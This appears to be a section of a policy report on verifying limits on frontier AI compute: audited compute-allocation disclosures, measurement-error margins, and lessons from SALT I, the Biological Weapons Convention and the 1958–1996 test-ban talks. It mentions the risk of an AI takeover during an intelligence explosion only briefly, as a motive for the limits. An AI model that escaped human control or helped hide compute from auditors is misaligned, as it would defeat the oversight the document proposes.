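A finer limit would let companies continue to train but restrict how much of their computing goes into making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a way to check this. They call it Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, and it has four steps:

1. The company logs everything its chips do. For a research job, the log includes the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. It also links to other jobs and AI agents that the job started.
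2. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work. The company converts time on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much computing was idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
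4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In one example, a company initially uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 2% for customer work whose results feed back into training. Other customer work uses 19%, safety filters 4% and other research 4%, and 7% is idle. After the company moves computing away from capabilities research, the first two categories fall from a combined 66% to 20%, and other customer work rises from 19% to 51%.

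Larsen and Dean (2026), in a blog version of the proposal, roughly estimate that a 15% ceiling from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the period when AI speeds up its own development) by a year. They think the extra year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable agreement. They published the proposal quickly and aren't very confident in any of its details.

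Dean and Larsen judge the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown. A company has limited reason to manipulate a disclosure that is only informative, but once the result determines how much research it may do, every classification affects its ability to compete. They worry most that a company might use computing that does not appear in its own accounts, or classify capabilities research as something else. Neither requires an executive to lie outright, because many employees could each choose the more convenient label. Some deception could also be deliberate, including by staff acting without their leaders' knowledge.

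The system's designers forecast that a more robust audit could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat, though this figure does not come from a trial. Lifland points out that such an audit has to look for hidden computing as well as check the reported allocation.

The effect of the 6% error also depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means six percentage points of a company's total computing, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, and a regulator who wanted to be sure that actual use stayed within 15% would have to set the ceiling for reported use at 9%. If it means 6% of the reported share, the true figure would be at most about 16%, so the error would hardly matter.

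Defining capabilities research could be a bigger problem than measuring it. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much work than too little. They point out that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exclude some safety work and services to outsiders, but suggest dropping exclusions that prove too hard to judge. A regulator could therefore start with a crude definition and add exceptions as auditors gain experience.

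The AI Futures Project would also simplify the auditors' work by requiring companies to use at least 25% of their computing for safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. Auditors would mainly need to check that a company had published the work, not decide whether it was really about safety. A company that used this computing to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors. But companies might also avoid experiments on their best models for fear of revealing how they work. The project would start at perhaps 5% to see how companies responded.

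Governments could instead restrict which models may help with research. A "deployment lag" might require a company to use only AI that is at least nine months old for this work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap on research compute to be about as good as a lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Verifying a lag takes more than checking a model's age. The auditor must also identify every model in use, decide which tasks count as AI research, and make sure that no newer model is running on hidden chips.

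A ceiling on capabilities research costs companies less than idle chips would, because customers can use the computing that researchers give up. The longer-term loss is harder to estimate. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving computing from capabilities research to safety research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better services. Taking the computing from customers instead doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Which loss is smaller depends on how much customers would gain from the finished technology, which nobody knows yet.

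American officials would also worry about China catching up. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. The AI Futures Project adds that a slower American frontier would give Chinese companies less to copy or steal. These arguments make a domestic ceiling more plausible as a first step, which would let auditors learn the work before a treaty depends on it.

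### Two treaties from 1972

In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and possession of biological weapons but included no inspections. In May the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements on nuclear missiles and missile defenses. These had no on-site inspections either, but both governments could check the main limits themselves.

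One of the SALT I agreements froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers and capped launchers on submarines for five years. Each side counted the other's launchers with national technical means, mainly satellite photographs. A missile silo is large, takes a long time to build and can't move. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal what the agreement covered. They also set up a commission to discuss anything suspicious.

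The United States and the Soviet Union chose to limit missile launchers in SALT I partly because satellites could count them. Satellites could not count the warheads inside the missiles, so the agreement left warheads unlimited, and both countries added many during the 1970s. A freeze on data centers could have a similar result if owners filled their existing buildings with better chips.

Detecting a breach didn't always end it quickly. The SALT I treaty on missile defenses restricted where each country could build large radars. In 1983 American satellites found one deep inside the Soviet Union, near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

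The Soviet Union also secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing the convention, and hid much of the work in an organization that supposedly made civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments were suspicious, but the convention gave them no right to send inspectors. The program stayed secret until the defectors whom Wasil and colleagues mention exposed it.

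SALT I was easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention, mainly because it limited large objects with an obvious military purpose. The convention restricted work according to its purpose, and legal and illegal work can look the same from outside. A laboratory can grow the same bacteria to make a vaccine or a weapon. Satellites would have been little help in checking compliance, and even inspectors would have struggled.

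Sealed chips and a construction freeze resemble SALT I because the verifier only has to see whether something exists or is switched on. A ceiling on capabilities research is more like the Biological Weapons Convention, because the same chips and much of the same code can serve permitted or restricted purposes. Such a ceiling needs auditors, logs and whistleblowers from the first day. Without them, governments would be relying on trust and the chance that a defector would reveal violations.

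### How measurement error sets the margin

Crude measurements can support a useful limit if negotiators leave a wide enough margin. Suppose two governments decide that it would be dangerous for either of them to run more than 10 million H100-equivalents. If a measurement can be wrong by a fraction e in either direction, the limit on the measured number has to be:

10 million × (1 − e)

An honest government also needs to avoid a false accusation. Its chips might appear more numerous than they are, so it can safely run only:

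10 million × (1 − e) ÷ (1 + e)

Clymer reports that intelligence agencies have historically estimated hidden military assets, such as tanks and warheads, with a median error of 15%. If the errors followed a bell curve, a government would need a margin of about 37% to be 95% sure of covering an underestimate, and the same margin for an overestimate. The table compares this with errors of 6% and 1%, which might be realistic for a good audit and a careful count by inspectors, respectively.

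| Measurement error | Limit on the measured number | Number an honest government can safely run | Capacity lost to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 6.3 million | 4.6 million | 5.4 million |
| 6% | 9.4 million | 8.9 million | 1.1 million |
| 1% | 9.9 million | 9.8 million | 0.2 million |

All three limits are meant to keep the true number of H100-equivalents below 10 million. The crude limit allows each government about 5.2 million fewer than the precise one, a difference worth roughly $156 billion at $30,000 each. Governments could start with the crude limit and raise it as their measurements improve.

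This works less well for chips that nobody has declared. Inspectors might count the declared chips to within 1%, but if a government could be hiding another 500,000, as in Plan A's scenario, negotiators would have to subtract those from the limit too. A more exact count of the declared chips would then help very little. If better algorithms also reduced the dangerous number of chips by a factor of three each year, it would fall to about 370,000 after three years, which is fewer than the hidden chips alone.

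## Whether waiting for verification amounts to indefinite delay

Governments could already check some limits with inspectors, electricity meters and auditors, so waiting for better tools is a choice. One objection to waiting is that it may never end. The argument has four premises:

1. Limits begin only when verification meets a standard.
2. Nobody is obliged to make verification meet it.
3. The standard rises as AI and methods of evasion improve.
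4. People who oppose limits can influence the standard.

If all four are true, limits may never begin, and no government would have to admit that it opposed them. This argument combines points that several authors make separately. Daley comes closest to making all of it, but wants to design verification better rather than drop it as a condition for limits.

### How well the premises hold up

Some people make limits conditional on verification. An analysis from Fudan University describes Anthropic's idea of a pause in which leading labs in several countries would stop together, provided the pause could be verified effectively. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists coordination with authoritarian governments as the last of three steps and warns that compliance will be hard to verify, but says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

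Governments can also drop the verification condition whenever they like. *The scramble*, a September 2026 post about how an American president might handle an AI emergency, predicts that leaders would use whatever they had rather than spend years setting up a technical bureaucracy. That is plausible, but a crisis serious enough to make them drop the condition might come too late for limits to help.

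Nobody currently has to deliver the tools. Amodo dates the field to a 2020 paper published a month before GPT-3, and six years later Amodo's own pilot covered one rack. But a government could change this without agreeing to any limit. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would give both countries the option of a limit later. Companies and philanthropists who want limits could also pay for more of the work.

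*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to expect the standard for verification to rise. In its model, two countries pause AI development for 36 months, and the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work on the first day. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the follower catches up faster if it starts cheating later, needing 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. A check that finds cheating within ten months would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

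Cheaper tools can offset this. In Gan's main example, the pause is worth the cost of monitoring until about month 19. Halving that cost extends the period to almost month 32, while doubling it would keep the countries from ever agreeing to pause. Gan chose the values for illustration, so the months aren't forecasts. Slower growth in computing power would also help, and MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would restrict research that could endanger its verification methods. But restrictions on chips or research are themselves limits, so governments can't use them while they are still waiting for limits to begin.

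Daley expects some of opponents' technical objections to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". Opponents gain a political advantage if they can present every hypothetical evasion as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. Some critics reject the whole approach. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that arms control's methods of counting and capping were never designed for it (NIPP, 2026). A better network tap is unlikely to persuade anyone who accepts that argument.

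Supporters of limits can influence the standard too, and they have their own reasons to exaggerate how well the tools work. Daley proposes testing the tools against threats the parties agree on in advance, with disclosed funding, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. This would make it harder to invent a new engineering objection each time an agreement was close.

Governments could appoint a responsible agency or drop the verification condition at any time, but they can't stop evasion methods from improving or opponents from lobbying. An open-ended wait could therefore easily become permanent, though it doesn't have to.

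### The case for waiting

If nobody can verify a limit, it restrains only those who choose to obey it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing in the National Institute's journal, claim that Beijing favors international arms control for AI partly because it intends to cheat. They argue that American companies would more or less obey a treaty because American law would enforce it, and that China's leaders know this. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues more mildly and more persuasively that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) likewise consider an arms control agreement only as strong as the ability to verify compliance. The Soviet biological weapons program gives a cautious government enough reason to worry about cheating, even if it doesn't believe Beijing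 has already decided to cheat.

How much the honest party loses depends on the limit. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing self-improving AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. He is much more worried about a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A mild limit could therefore rely on weaker checks than a pause would need.

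In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to deter cheating, because a country that is caught loses the benefits of the pause. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Such weak checks might work against a rival that weighs the gains and losses as Gan does, but would protect poorly against one that values a lead more highly.

False accusations are another danger. If inspectors checked 99 data centers every quarter, and each check had a 1% chance of wrongly indicating a violation, they would raise about four false alarms a year. In Gan's model, every finding is true, and the other country responds by restarting its own program. A false finding that led to the same response would end a pause that both countries had kept. Accusations have also damaged real agreements. Russia suspended its participation in New START after accusing the United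 States of noncompliance, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts.

Daley warns that apparently harmless compliance data could reveal how often a lab runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is. Later improvements in verification can't undo this disclosure, because a rival that has stored the data can analyze it again with better AI. Governments therefore have some reason to wait for tools that can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, an ability Daley calls "filterability". Nobody yet knows whether such filtering is possible against a state.

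Finally, a weak first treaty might make later ones harder. During the nuclear test-ban talks, Western governments thought a treaty without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent, according to ADST (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections. A failed treaty might also discredit the whole idea of limits. The history of the test ban gives some evidence on both points.

### The nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1996

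The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958 and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and proposed a monitoring network of 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America, which would have detected 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year while the three governments negotiated. After a rush of last-minute tests, all three stopped testing that fall, without a treaty or inspections.

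The moratorium lasted almost three years, but the talks went badly. New American data cast doubt on the experts' conclusions, though according to Burr and Montford those doubts turned out to be wrong. Secretary of State Christian Herter would have accepted an "imperfect" system that was good enough to discourage cheating, while conservative Republican senators insisted on an ironclad one.

By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had nearly agreed on a ban that covered all but small underground nuclear tests, with a moratorium on those. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. Then, in May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit where the leaders might have reached agreement collapsed.

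In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, against an American proposal for 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in spies, according to TIME. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union was again talking about two or three. President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work, Burr and Montford report, but the two countries never reached that agreement.

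Meanwhile the moratorium had ended. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. By comparison, they and Britain had carried out 231 atmospheric tests in the six years from 1953 to 1958.

On July 15, 1963, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union opened talks in Moscow on a partial nuclear test ban, and they signed it 21 days later. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The United States had suggested this kind of ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected it until 1963. The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests and the fallout they caused, but underground testing became routine.

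The comprehensive ban took another 33 years. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the ban's monitoring system. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The monitoring network now has about 300 sensor stations, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

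Even then, the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Earlier that month, *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Spring, 1999) had argued that overly ambitious arms control often has adverse results.

### How far verification caused the delay

Daley's view that the inspection numbers were political judgments fits the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, which records that officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections it needed.

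Daley illustrates how opponents of a test ban used real uncertainty with the example of cavity decoupling, in which a country sets off a bomb inside a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic signal. This was physically possible, but how well it would hide a test depended on the rock, the digging and any other traces the work left. Opponents emphasized the assumptions most favorable to a cheater, while supporters emphasized the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

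According to Daley, such disputes can escalate in a cycle. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more uncertainty about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of verification. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can even make agreement harder, because it lets inspectors learn more secrets from the same data.

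Verification clearly influenced which tests governments banned first, but is harder to blame for most of the 33 years that followed. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing in all environments to maintain superiority, so better seismometers would not have satisfied them. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson already reported that advances in detection had made the American demand for inspections look unwarranted. Science for Peace (1984) blames factions in both countries that resisted any compromise.

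The moratorium collapsed because the Soviet Union openly resumed nuclear testing, which no monitoring network could have prevented. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists doubts about verification as one of several problems in the talks, along with domestic pressure to test and the competition for public opinion. The comprehensive ban came only after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia had already stopped testing.

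The two causes can't be completely separated. Khrushchev's unwillingness was partly a reaction to the inspections, and American opponents would have had a weaker case without real gaps in detection. But unwillingness looks like the bigger cause. This fits the view in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* that negotiated restraint becomes impossible when leaders expect compromise to hurt them at home more than it benefits them. Better AI verification would remove one argument against limits, but governments would still have to want limits.

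The history also gives mixed evidence about starting early. Governments signed a test ban treaty less than two years after the moratorium collapsed, so its failure didn't discredit the idea, but the burst of testing in between was a serious setback. The partial ban may also have delayed the complete one. Fallout had caused much of the public opposition to testing, and once the explosions moved underground, governments were probably under less pressure to stop them. An AI limit that stopped only the most visible projects could delay a complete limit in the same way.

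### A simple model of the choice

Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, recognized some risk in the American position on inspections but thought that the country faced more risk without a test ban than with one. The same comparison is possible for AI. Starting now with a crude limit is better than waiting when:

h × T > L + C

Here h is the harm the crude limit would prevent in each year of waiting, and T is the number of years until better tools are ready. L is the expected loss from undetected cheating under the crude limit. C is the extra cost of using a crude limit for those years, such as from idle chips and wide safety margins.

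The amounts in the table are invented and in billions of dollars.

| | Long wait, lower risk of cheating | Short wait, higher risk of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per year of waiting | 100 | 100 |
| Years waited | 5 | 2 |
| **Total harm from waiting** | **500** | **200** |
| Chance of undetected cheating | 15% | 25% |
| Loss if it happens | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss from cheating | 150 | 250 |
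| Extra cost of the crude limit, at 40 a year | 200 | 80 |
| **Total cost of starting now** | **350** | **330** |
| Better choice | Start now | Wait |

In both cases, each year of a crude limit prevents 100 in harm and costs 40, a net gain of 60. Starting now is better if the wait is longer than 150 ÷ 60 = 2.5 years in the first case, or 250 ÷ 60 = 4.2 years in the second. Putting on-chip mechanisms in most of the world's chips would take an estimated four and a half to seven years, so if governments insisted on that first, starting now would be better in both cases.

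People who disagree about waiting mostly disagree about these inputs. Amodei believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, which implies a high value for h. Someone who agreed with Dodge and Hochberg might put the chance of cheating at 100%. With the other numbers unchanged, that person would prefer to wait unless the tools would take more than 16.7 years. If the harm per year of waiting were below 40, waiting would be better however long it took.

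In the model, an open-ended wait is also risky because even an unlikely long delay can raise the average wait enough to make starting now better. If the tools in the second case instead have an 80% chance of being ready in two years and a 20% chance of taking 20, the average wait is 5.6 years, and starting now is better by 60 × 5.6 − 250 = 86.

The result changes if the crude limit starts automatically after four years when the tools aren't ready. If the tools arrive in two years, waiting is still better by 130. If they don't, the government gets the crude limit and its risk of cheating anyway, and has lost four years of net gains, or 240. On average, waiting is better by 0.8 × 130 − 0.2 × 240 = 56. With a deadline, a government that distrusts its rival can reasonably wait for better tools.

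### A gate that can expire

Under an open-ended condition, limits begin whenever verification is ready. Negotiators could add a deadline, a named party responsible for the work, a budget, and a cruder fallback limit that takes effect if the tools are late. The table matches each feature to the premise it addresses.

| Feature | What governments would agree on | Premise it answers | Remaining weakness |
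|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | A date on which some limit begins, whether or not the tools are ready | Limits begin only when verification meets a standard | They can postpone the date |
| Named owner | An agency or joint body that must deliver the tools and report on progress | Nobody is obliged to meet the standard | The owner may lack access or authority |
| Budget | Several years of money for engineers, test clusters and red teams | Nobody is obliged to meet the standard; evasion improves | Money can't buy a rival's consent |
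| Fallback limit | A cruder limit that existing tools can check | Opponents can influence the standard | Opponents can try to weaken the fallback |

Several of these features have precedents. Eisenhower's original offer to stop nuclear testing was for one year. START had a 15-year term, and New START had a ten-year term, extendable by up to five years. These all set end dates for limits, but a policy that delays limits until verification is ready needs a start date.

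The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which the United States created under Kennedy in 1961, could be a model for an agency responsible for AI verification tools. According to an account from the Hoover Institution, ACDA was meant to keep skilled people working on arms control indefinitely, rather than put one "czar" in charge of a single issue. An AI agency would need the same permanence because it would have to keep improving its tools after the first limit took effect.

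The 1963 treaty worked much like a fallback limit, but nobody had agreed in advance that it would take effect if the comprehensive talks failed. If the negotiators had agreed to this in 1958, with a two-year deadline, the ban on atmospheric tests would have been due before the burst of testing in 1961 and 1962. However, the Soviet Union might have refused to sign.

None of the four features fully deals with the rising standard. Negotiators could fix the standard in writing and allow changes only at scheduled reviews, which would prevent opponents from adding a new requirement every month. But a standard that never changed would become dangerous, since Gan's example shows that a check that was once fast enough can become too slow. Gan suggests response times that vary with the date, an earlier scheduled restart or additional safeguards.

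If the fallback is more restrictive than the precise limit, chip owners have a reason to help finish the tools on time. OpenAI's proposal uses a similar incentive. Constantin reported that it would require developers to show that safeguards work before building more capable AI. But if the fallback is too expensive, governments will probably postpone the deadline.

A fallback can also favor one side. A freeze on new data centers, for example, would preserve the American lead in computing power and give American officials a reason to let the research run late. China would have good reason to reject that fallback, or to demand that any freeze apply only to the country with more chips until the other caught up.
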